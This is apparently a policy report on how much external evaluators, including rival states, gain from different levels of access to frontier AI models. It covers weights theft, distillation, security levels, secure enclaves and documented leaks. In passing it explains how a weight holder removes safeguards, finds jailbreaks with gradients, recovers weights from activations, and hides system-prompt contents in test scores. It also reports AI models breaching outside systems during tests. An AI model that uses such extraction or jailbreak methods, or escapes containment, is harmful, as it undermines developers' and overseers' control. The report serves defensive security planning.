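A developer can supervise visitors closely. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. If an evaluator has its own copy of the weights, a contract could require deleting it by a certain date, but the developer cannot reliably check that nobody made another.

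### What the holder of a copy can do

Anyone who holds a model's weights and has suitable chips and software can run the model without the developer. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". If the holder uses the model for hacking, the developer can't read the holder's prompts, limit their attempts or close their account.

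Someone who holds the weights can also change the model freely, including by removing its refusals and filters. Criminals have already adapted downloadable models. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a phishing and malware tool that appeared in 2023. Its creator claimed to have trained the open model GPT-J on confidential data about malware.

An honest evaluator benefits from this freedom too. It can train the model on classified examples without showing them to a foreign company.

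The weights file also reveals the model's architecture. It contains every matrix in the model, so an engineer can read off the width, depth and vocabulary size in minutes, while other testers have to infer them from outputs.

A rival developer with a copy of the weights has an excellent source of training data. It can generate as many answers as its chips allow, with the raw chain of thought and the full probabilities for every token, and the original developer can't secretly substitute a weaker model. The rival could even skip distillation and continue training the copy.

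Finally, a holder of the weights can look for jailbreaks without the developer seeing its attempts. It can calculate gradients, improve an attack through thousands of failures, and then try the finished attack on the public service. This would work best if the service used the same weights. The developer's filters could still block the attack, since the holder may not have had a copy of them to test against.

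### What the weights leave out

The weights don't include the training data, the training code, the results of failed experiments or the skill of the people who built the model. However, Hurel and colleagues note that researchers have extracted part of GPT-2's training data from the model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model. Extracted fragments of text still don't show how the developer chose and mixed the full dataset.

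Having a model's weights is different from knowing how to make the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who stole the technique before its publication would not have had a model to use, but could have improved every later language model they trained. Someone who steals weights has one finished model and still has to work out how to build the next.

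Between 2012 and 2023, better methods meant that the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some techniques more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model. But they add that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to follow it.

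A state with no strong AI developers would therefore probably gain more from the weights, which it could use immediately, while a state whose developers are a few months behind might prefer the recipe.

### The chips needed to run a copy

Developers often store each weight in one byte when they run a model. A model with a trillion weights then takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A byte is eight bits, so over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would take

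8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes at full speed.

Running the model requires more equipment, because the chips need to keep the weights in fast memory. Nvidia's H200 AI chip has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, and a typical server contains eight of these chips. The estimates below reserve a quarter of the memory for the text the model is processing. Li's estimates of model size are rough.

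| Model | Weights | Size of file | Transfer time | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Li's estimate) | 3.5 trillion | 3.5 terabytes | 47 minutes | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (Li's estimate) | 4.7 trillion | 4.7 terabytes | 63 minutes | 6 |

Assuming each server costs $400,000, six would cost $2.4 million. Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the number of servers needed, but might make the model's answers worse.

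The number of tokens two servers could produce depends on how many weights the model uses for each token. Suppose the hypothetical model has a mixture-of-experts design and uses 50 billion of its trillion weights per token. Each token then requires about 100 billion calculations, or two per weight used. The servers' sixteen H200s can perform at most about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second at this precision, enough for 320,000 tokens. In practice they would produce far fewer, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At about 3% of the maximum, they would produce roughly 10,000 tokens a second, or 864 million a day.

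At that rate, two servers could run 200 hacking agents at once, each generating 50 tokens a second. They could produce the 241 million output tokens estimated earlier for a large government test in under seven hours. If the roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 were each 5,000 tokens long, the two servers could generate that many samples in less than five days. These figures leave out the time the model spends processing its input, which can be considerable for agents.

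#### Chip supply as a limit

A rival would need far more chips to offer the model to the public. If 100 million people each received ten 500-token answers daily, the service would have to produce 500 billion tokens a day. That would take about 580 pairs of servers, or 9,300 chips, running continuously, plus more for busy hours.

A chip shortage would therefore restrict a commercial service much more than an intelligence agency. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. At the price assumed above, $500 million would buy about 10,000 H200s, roughly what the public service would need. DeepSeek's chips may be less powerful than H200s, and it needs them for its own models. But a state with even one developer of this size could easily find 16 chips for its hackers.

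Having the weights also lets a rival skip training the model, the step that a lack of chips hinders most. The computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. This makes weights an attractive target for a state that export controls have cut off from the best chips. That state would still need large numbers of chips to train a successor.

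### How quickly a copy loses value

A copy stays the same while other developers' models improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine the fivefold annual growth in training computation with roughly threefold annual gains from better methods. Together, these multiply "effective" computation by about 15 each year. Compared with the newest model, a copy that was at the frontier t months ago would have

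15^(−t/12)

of the effective computation behind it. That is about 41% after four months, 16% after eight and 7% after a year. A model's usefulness falls much more slowly than this, because a model trained with half the computation can still do far more than half the tasks. The estimate of efficiency gains also comes from older models, so the true rate may now be different.

A rival state would care more about how soon it could get an equally good model without stealing one. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months in hacking. If that lag continues, a copy stolen a month before release would be better than any downloadable model for about five to eight months. After that, anyone could download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards.

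Having a model's weights can remain an advantage even after a competitor releases an equally capable model. When GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview at hacking, OpenAI's customers still had to deal with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but someone with a copy of either model's weights would not have had to.

The copy's advantage could also be shorter, because a rival may have strong unreleased models. But some gains would outlast that advantage, such as a model the rival had trained on the copy's answers. A jailbreak found using the copy could be useful for as long as the original model stayed on sale.

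The value of stolen techniques and weights is hard to estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't estimate what stealing a technique would be worth, though they note that some forecasting studies have tried. The cost of training doesn't determine what stolen weights are worth either. DeepSeek estimated the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The analysts' estimate of its total hardware spending is about 90 times as high, but that hardware served more than one model. A thief who would otherwise have built a similar model saves an amount between those two figures, while one who would have waited for an open-weight model saves only a few months.

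### Theft and RAND's security levels

If a developer sends weights to an evaluator, thieves can try to steal them from either organisation. The standard reference on this risk is the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Picking AI's Brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that RAND grouped these into nine categories, such as running unauthorised code on the developer's machines and compromising existing credentials.

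RAND also defined five security levels, based on the attackers a system can probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | The leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations |
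| 5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

At level 2, the weights must stay on servers, not laptops. This is possible because weights are a file that a company can keep in a few places, while knowledge of training methods is spread across documents, conversations and employees' memories. Giving an evaluator a copy reduces that advantage by adding another place to protect. A developer that protects its own servers to level 4 gains little if the evaluator's network is only at level 2. But a government's classified network may be more secure than the developer's.

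#### What developers have reached

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers were still some way from the highest security levels. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had implemented its ASL-3 security standard, which aims to protect the weights against most attackers but doesn't cover states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security between about level 2 and level 4, depending on a model's abilities, but this doesn't show that any company has reached those levels. Neither statement is an independent assessment.

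The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that security level 3 was appropriate for the models of its time because criminals might steal weights and publish them. A developer mainly worried about a rival state would need level 4 or 5.

Level 5 had no detailed standard until May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines the level as protection that could plausibly defeat attackers with a state's resources and "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that comparable protection for training methods might require government help and take years to build. At that level, employees might face travel bans and have to live on site.

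Outside partners can be a security risk even when nobody has access to the weights. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its restricted release began, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Using the model was less serious than having a copy of it, because Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

RAND's security levels are useful for judging whether a friendly government can keep a copy of the weights safe from others. They are of little use when the evaluator works for a rival state, because the developer would be giving the weights to the kind of attacker that levels 4 and 5 are meant to keep out.

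### The LLaMA leak

The best-documented leak of weights after a developer shared them with outsiders happened in February 2023 or soon after. Meta gave approved researchers its new language model, LLaMA, that February, and someone soon put the full model, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. They cite a letter to Meta's chief executive in which US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised the company for not restricting access to the model.

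Meta could not recall the copies. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so anyone with an ordinary hard drive could store a copy. Meta had given the model to many people, and it took only one of them to release it.

The leak is strong evidence that approving recipients doesn't by itself protect a file. It is weaker evidence about the risk from one government institute with screened staff and a secure network. No rival state is known to have been responsible for the leak, but a state that wanted an advantage would have a good reason to keep its copy secret, so this kind of theft might never become public.

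Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high when evaluators can read a model's internals, and mention badly configured cloud storage as one possible cause.

LLaMA also shows how quickly weights can lose their commercial value. In July 2023, five months after sharing the first version with researchers, Meta publicly released the weights of its successor, Llama 2. By then, a secret copy of the first model would have been worth very little. A leaked copy would not lose its value this way if the developer kept all its best models closed.

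### Whether a government evaluator has held the weights

At least one government laboratory has held the weights of a closed frontier model, but it is not known to have used them for a pre-release test. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which works on American nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips. If these are the smaller version, with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, the machine could hold more than 200 copies of a one-terabyte model.

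An OpenAI representative and armed guards brought o3's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article that van der Weij quotes in an online post. The public had already had access to o3 for several weeks, so the laboratory had no head start.

The planned installation was also meant for research rather than model evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes it as a shared resource for researchers at three national laboratories. Los Alamos lists the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats among the subjects they would study. Los Alamos also evaluates models. In an earlier, separate project with OpenAI, it planned to measure how much GPT-4o helped people carry out standard tasks in a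 biology laboratory, but GPT-4o had already been released.

The Los Alamos installation shows that a developer can send a closed model to a government it trusts and run it there on a classified network. The laboratory's staff may not have been able to read or copy the weights, though, because a developer can install a model in a secure enclave, which is designed to keep the weights unreadable even to the machine's owner.

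There is no comparable public evidence for AISI and CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 accounts of working with the two institutes mention no transfer of weights. CAISI may have received weights since then, given its permission to test in classified environments, and neither institute would necessarily announce a transfer.

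## Whether tests can be arranged so that less gets out

During a test, the developer wants to protect the model's weights, its design and often its raw chain of thought, while the evaluator wants to protect its questions. It does so because some government questions are classified and because a developer that has seen the questions might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

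Test arrangements that protect the developer's secrets often expose the evaluator's, and vice versa. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

An evaluator may also reveal information about itself through the model it is testing. AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, blocked most of its network access, and asked it to find out what it could. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. If the model behind such an agent runs on the developer's servers, everything the agent reads passes through them.

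### RUSI's protective measures

In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues listed technical, procedural and contractual measures for each risk they identified. The table summarizes the entries most relevant to leaks. The developer is responsible for all the technical measures and shares responsibility for nearly all the others with the evaluator.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
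| Model theft | Watermarked outputs; secure enclaves; systems that block export | Session logs; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Duty to destroy data |
| Reconstruction of how the model was built | Interfaces limited to the agreed test | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on "distillation-style" logging; non-compete clauses |
| Jailbreaks | Sandboxed fine-tuning | Limited testing period; coordinated disclosure | Agreement on responsible disclosure |
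| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves and workspaces | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Access that outlasts the test | Credentials that expire automatically | Termination checklists | Expiry clauses |

RUSI doesn't define "distillation-style" logging. The term probably means collecting answers in bulk to train another model. It can't cover all saved transcripts, because the same table calls for policies on how evaluators retain them. But a file of prompts and answers that an evaluator keeps to check its scores could also serve as a training set, and the developer can't see how the file is used on the evaluator's machines. The ban therefore gives the developer grounds to sue or end the contract, but it doesn't prevent distillation. A watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the text, might help the developer show later where a rival's training data came from.

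Hurel and colleagues designed these measures for access that a developer grants for legitimate purposes, under a contract or memorandum. If the evaluator worked for a rival state, the developer could rely only on measures that work without the evaluator's goodwill, which are mostly technical.

### Query limits and logs

A limit on queries is easy to impose, but it prevents only mass collection of answers. A tester could still collect a set as small as the one in *s1*. The limit can also cause testers to miss rare dangerous behavior. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts, a tester has about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once in 50 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

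Logs let a developer notice requests unrelated to the agreed test and close the account, but they also record the evaluator's questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google and others have long protected outside testers' prompts through contracts and "zero-logging" protocols, which keep no record of them. The evaluator has to trust that promise, and a developer that keeps it loses its best way of detecting distillation. As a compromise, the developer could record only the number and length of requests, which would still reveal mass collection of the model's outputs.

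### Interfaces for internal analysis

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. A developer can let evaluators examine some of those internals through an interface on its own servers, but it has to be careful about what the interface returns.

Suppose a model has 64 layers and a width of 8,192, and stores each internal value in two bytes. One set of activations per layer takes up about a megabyte per token, or about a gigabyte for a 1,000-token answer. Anyone who receives these activations can learn the model's width by counting the values in each set, and its depth by counting the sets for each token.

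Raw values can even reveal weights. Suppose the interface returns both the numbers that enter one of the model's matrices, W, and the numbers that leave it. The tester puts the inputs for d tokens side by side in a matrix X, where d is the number of values in each input, and the outputs in a matrix Y. If the inputs are independent, then

Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

With 8,192 inputs per token, a tester could recover that matrix from about 8,192 tokens, the length of a long article. Rounding would make the result approximate, and the tester would have to repeat the process for every matrix. Recovering the matrices would be much harder if the tester saw only the values passed between whole layers.

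For this reason, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that gives testers analytical results without the weights, followed by a controlled export stage that limits how much they can extract. In the test for political pandering described earlier, for example, the auditor could train a small classifier on the model's activations inside the developer's system. Only the classifier's accuracy, a single number, would need to leave that system. But the auditor couldn't examine the activations to explain a surprising result, or use a method the interface doesn't support.

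### Work on the developer's premises

On-site work protects files better than it protects ideas. Charnock and colleagues suggest banning wireless connections on devices the company doesn't own and separating duties among staff, in addition to the escorts and reading rooms mentioned earlier. These measures make it hard to take a million answers off site, but they do little to stop someone from remembering a training recipe that fits in two sentences.

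Visitors also have to bring their questions into the developer's building, and may have to run them on its computers without their own tools. The developer has to assign staff to supervise the visitors. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have few people experienced with such safeguards, or none with time to spare.

Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, so that auditors see only the result. This would leave auditors less to remember, but they would have to trust the summary. The group also wants waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. These could delay an auditor's move to a competitor, but they wouldn't stop a government official from briefing government colleagues.

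### Tests that the developer runs

An evaluator can also send its questions and marking program to the developer, which runs them and returns the scores. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a similar arrangement for data. Outsiders could use the non-profit's PySyft software to evaluate a non-public training dataset held by the research group EleutherAI without receiving the data.

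If the developer runs the tests and returns only scores, the evaluator gets no transcripts to train on and cannot explore the model. But the developer sees every question unless the system hides them. A fixed set of questions is also a poor way to look for jailbreaks, because testers use each failed attempt to choose the next one. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer tested the right model and reported the scores honestly.

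#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for some of that trust. It lets one party prove a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. For a model test, it could work in three steps.

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, c = H(W, r). Here W stands for all the weights, r is a secret random number, and H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find different weights that give the same fingerprint.
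2. The evaluator sends a question, x. The developer returns an answer, y, with a proof that it knows values of W and r that match the fingerprint and that the model with those weights answers x with y.
3. The evaluator checks the proof without learning the weights.

The developer can't secretly switch models between questions. If it attached similar proofs to the answers it gave customers, they could check that the model on sale was the one tested. But in this basic form the developer still sees the questions, and the evaluator still gets the answers. The proof also doesn't show whether the developer trained the model to hide an ability.

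The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier needs about 100 billion calculations per token, and the proof would have to cover all of them. Charnock and colleagues consider both zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves still too inefficient for reliable use at large scale.

### How a secure enclave serves both sides

According to Anthropic, the hardware in a secure enclave blocks even the operating system from reading the memory, disables debugging tools, and can produce a signed proof of which program is running. Trask and colleagues use these features to protect both the model and the questions.

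1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and evaluator each check that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both over encrypted connections.
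5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Both sides have to trust the manufacturer to keep the chip's secrets and not to collude with the company that owns the machine. They also need to know that the agreed software has no flaw that lets data out. Anyone can inspect open-source software, but the chip's lowest layers of code are closed.

Each side may also want to hide some of its own code. Trask and colleagues address this by restricting the hidden code to functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

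This trust would be harder to establish between rival states. The chips in the trials below came from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies, so a Chinese institute, for example, would have to believe that those companies hadn't helped the US government break into the enclave. An American developer would hesitate to send weights to an enclave in the institute's building. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that earlier enclaves were vulnerable to attacks that deliberately caused hardware faults or used indirect clues such as timing. A state that held the machine would have plenty of time to try such attacks.

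An enclave can also make distillation harder to detect. If the developer can't see the questions or answers, it can't tell whether the evaluator is running a safety test or collecting training data. The developer would have to rely on limiting what leaves the enclave.

### Trials of private evaluation

OpenMined ran the first small trial in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. A second trial, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026, used real secrets. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, supplied AVERI's questions.

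| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | Unused MLCommons prompts; Singapore's private prompts on locally relevant harmful content |
| Machine | Microsoft's cloud, with Nvidia H100 technology | Google's cloud, with one H100 chip |
| What was secret | Nothing | The weights and the questions |

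The 2024 test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The participants spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but wouldn't be with an unreleased model.

In the 2026 trial, AVERI and Singapore's institute could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Trask and colleagues' report gives neither the number of prompts nor the scores, so the trial is evidence that the arrangement can work, but not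 that it produces better results. Trask and colleagues also come from the organisations that took part.

Google had more control than the general design requires. It owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the enclave. Some of its proprietary code was not open to inspection, because replacing it would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, but a government might not accept them if its questions were classified or it regarded the United States as a rival.

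The trial did not prevent distillation. AVERI's staff decrypted and assessed the model's answers, so the full text left the enclave. This mattered little for a model whose card Google had published more than a year earlier (*Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, 2025). With an unreleased model, the same arrangement would protect the weights but still give the evaluator answers that could be used for distillation.

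Even the choice of machine may have revealed an upper limit on the model's size. The H100 had 80 gigabytes of memory. If that memory held all of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's weights, the model has fewer than 40 billion weights at two bytes each, or fewer than 80 billion at one byte each.

#### Larger models and deeper analysis

Models with trillions of weights need many chips working together. The 2024 group warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model, and Trask and colleagues leave larger clusters to future work. However, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain has run GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight H200 chips, and used a tool from AISI to study the model's internal values. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Both work for Tinfoil, whose enclave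 service Pour Demain used.

The enclave caused a much larger slowdown during deeper analysis. Normally the processor records a long sequence of instructions once, then has the AI chips replay it for each token. AISI's tool can't copy out the model's internal values during a replay, so it makes the processor send the instructions one by one. In an enclave, encryption slows down each send. The table gives one set of measurements.

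| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| One instruction at a time | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| One instruction at a time, with AISI's tool | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

For GLM-5.1, the enclave added about 7% to the running time normally and 33% with the tool. These percentages understate the total slowdown, because the tool is slow even outside an enclave. In the table, a run with both the tool and the enclave took nearly five times as long as an ordinary run. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid some of the delay.

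AISI and CAISI could both use this technology, but no public source shows that either has tested an unreleased frontier model with it. NIST expects CAISI's work with OpenMined to use PySyft, the software used in the 2024 and 2026 trials.

### Joint exercises without unreleased models

Governments can also avoid the problem by practising on models that are already public. The international network of AI institutes did this in its first joint exercise, in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A later exercise compared tests in several languages on other open-weight models. Institutes could run the same questions, compare their scores and find out whether differences came from the model or from their methods, without any developer having to reveal anything new.

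Governments can learn how to test from an exercise like this, but they don't learn what risks the next model poses, as they could from joint tests like the American and British ones of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The network's exercises are a better example for rival governments, which could compare methods without first agreeing on who may see an unreleased model.

### What gets out under any arrangement

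Even the strictest arrangement would release scores, because an evaluation is useless if nobody learns the result. But scores contain very little data. Fifty whole-number percentages fit into about 42 bytes, less than a line of text. A dishonest evaluator could write a marking program that disguised part of the model's answers, or of a hidden system prompt, as scores. At 42 bytes per test, extracting a 4,200-character system prompt would take 100 tests, but extracting a terabyte of weights would take about 24 billion. A developer could make even the prompt extraction impractical by rounding the scores and limiting the number of tests.

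Releasing only scores also makes the test worse. Testers read transcripts to find out whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, refused the task or misused a tool. Testers who read them will remember some of what they saw, and no enclave or contract can erase it from their memory.

### Documented leaks through outsiders

Apart from the LLaMA leak, the best-known case is the one mentioned earlier, in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they got in through a system Anthropic reserved for outside vendors. They belonged to a private online channel that gathered information about unreleased models.

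The group used Mythos regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the announcement, so Anthropic's controls had apparently failed to shut the group out quickly. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the vendor's system. The vendors helped with model development, so the case shows the danger of giving outsiders accounts, but not that evaluators are especially careless.

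Hurel and colleagues describe a smaller leak, also through a contractor. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that a company working for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone. It contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, information that a competitor might want. There was no evidence that anyone had misused it.

Developers also leak information about their models. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that these included draft announcements that named the model and described its hacking ability. The public therefore learned about the model roughly two weeks before Anthropic officially announced it.

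None of these cases involved a government institute, but this is weak evidence that institutes don't leak. Hurel and colleagues point out that there is no comprehensive system for publicly reporting the misuse or exploitation of AI models. A developer may also prefer to settle a leak privately.

Even incidents that several companies know about can take weeks to become public. In late July 2026, Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last. These were failures to contain a model, not leaks of a developer's secrets. A leak of test transcripts could easily go undisclosed for much longer, because it harms no outside victim who might complain.

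## How much each level of access would help a rival state

Even without access to an unreleased model, a rival state would learn a good deal from its own models, the released product, the system cards that developers publish at launch, and espionage. Access helps the state only if it provides something more or provides it sooner. If the state's hackers would have found a jailbreak a week after launch, finding it in a test a month before launch gains them five weeks. A copy of a closed model's weights would help much more, because the launch would not have provided one.

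### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The nearest published answer is the Access–Risk Matrix by Hurel and colleagues for RUSI, which rates how much each kind of access contributes to eight risks. The table gives the ratings for four kinds of access. A dash means the matrix has no rating. "Changing internals" includes both fine-tuning and rewriting the weights directly.

| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data and methods |
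|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Reconstruction of how the model was built | Low | Medium | – | High |
| Manipulation of the model | – | – | High | Medium |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Real-world misuse | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
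| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | – | High | – |

A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for an attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" access helps considerably but isn't the main mechanism, and "low" access helps only a little or indirectly. Under these definitions, querying rates higher for jailbreaks than reading internals does, because an attacker has to send the model prompts to jailbreak it but doesn't have to see inside it, even though gradients make jailbreaks easier to find.

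The columns also overlap, because someone with a copy of the weights can query, read and change the model. A developer that hands over the weights therefore takes on the highest rating from each of the first three columns, except for manipulation, since a rival that alters its own copy doesn't affect anybody else's.

#### How RUSI made the ratings

Hurel and colleagues consulted their 39 experts in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and in individual conversations. Between workshops, they asked for comments on drafts of the matrix, and reviewers commented on the paper in early 2026. They also used academic research and public reports of incidents, but ran no experiments. They call the ratings indicative and expect some to change with the context.

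The matrix cites published research for the high rating on jailbreaks through queries and for the claim that fine-tuning can remove safety training. It cites no source for the high rating on reconstruction from training data and methods, which rests on the experts' judgement. That rating is still plausible, since a rival's engineers could follow the documented methods.

The matrix leaves out government evaluators, so some of its ratings may be too low for a rival state's institute. A private evaluator that misused its access would risk its business, while a state could treat misuse as part of an intelligence operation and give the results to skilled hackers. This omission matters more here than Google's support for the project, which did not obviously push the ratings in either direction.

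In another respect, the ratings may be too high, because they compare having a kind of access with not having it, and a rival will often get similar access later. Query access is rated high for helping with jailbreaks, but anyone with an account can send prompts after launch, so a rival would get most of that help without a pre-release test. This objection doesn't apply to the high rating for theft through reading internals, because customers can't read a closed model's weights even after launch.

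Hurel and colleagues also warn that an attacker can use low-risk access to scout a system before breaking in. An evaluator's account may reach servers that customers can't, and a state's hackers could search those servers for weak points. This risk depends more on how the developer separates the test from its other systems than on whether the evaluator may fine-tune the model.

### What the rival would have anyway

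Suppose an evaluator learns something useful. Let R be the number of months until customers can get the same thing, O the number until the rival's own developers can match it, and S the number until spies or a leak provide it. The access then gives the rival an advantage for

W = min(R, O, S)

months, because the advantage ends as soon as any of the three would have supplied the same thing. If customers will never get it, only O and S matter. W measures how long the help lasts and leaves out how valuable it is. A month with a model's weights could be worth far more than a month with its test scores.

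The best evidence on O is the lag between open and closed models, which AISI measured at four to seven months in hacking. American officials had for years estimated that the US led China by about six months, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. In May 2026, some officials and people in the industry thought Mythos and GPT-5.5 had widened the lead to between nine months and a year. Others were more cautious because China had caught up quickly before.

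Forecasts of when China will have a model as capable as Mythos fall in a similar range. The American think tank IAPS expects one by February 2027, ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A co-founder of Zhipu, which sells AI models and so has a reason to sound confident, said China would have one before the end of 2026.

Even an accurate figure for the lead wouldn't settle how much losing a month of it matters. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on benchmarks over the past year, and that fear of losing a race makes people overreact to selective evidence of Chinese strength. If so, officials might also overestimate what a rival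 would gain from a test.

S is the hardest of the three to estimate, because spies try to avoid detection. In June 2026, a press report said the US government suspected that someone in China had access to Mythos. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the report could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. This is not enough to conclude that a rival already had the model.

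A restricted release does create more opportunities for espionage. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the US government and more than 40 other organisations. If each of 40 partners had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

The 1% is only an assumption, but small risks add up quickly across many partners. One more equally careful organisation would raise the total risk by less than a percentage point. A rival state's evaluator would raise it much more if it intended to pass on its access.

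### The levels of access compared

Black-box access can mean testing roughly the version that customers will buy, or testing a helpful-only model with its raw chain of thought. The table below gives each its own column because they would help a rival so differently. E marks an entry that rests on evidence or follows from how the access works, and J marks one that is mainly a judgement.

| | Black-box: customer version | Black-box: helpful-only model and raw chain of thought | Fine-tuning through an interface | Copy of the weights |
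|---|---|---|---|---|
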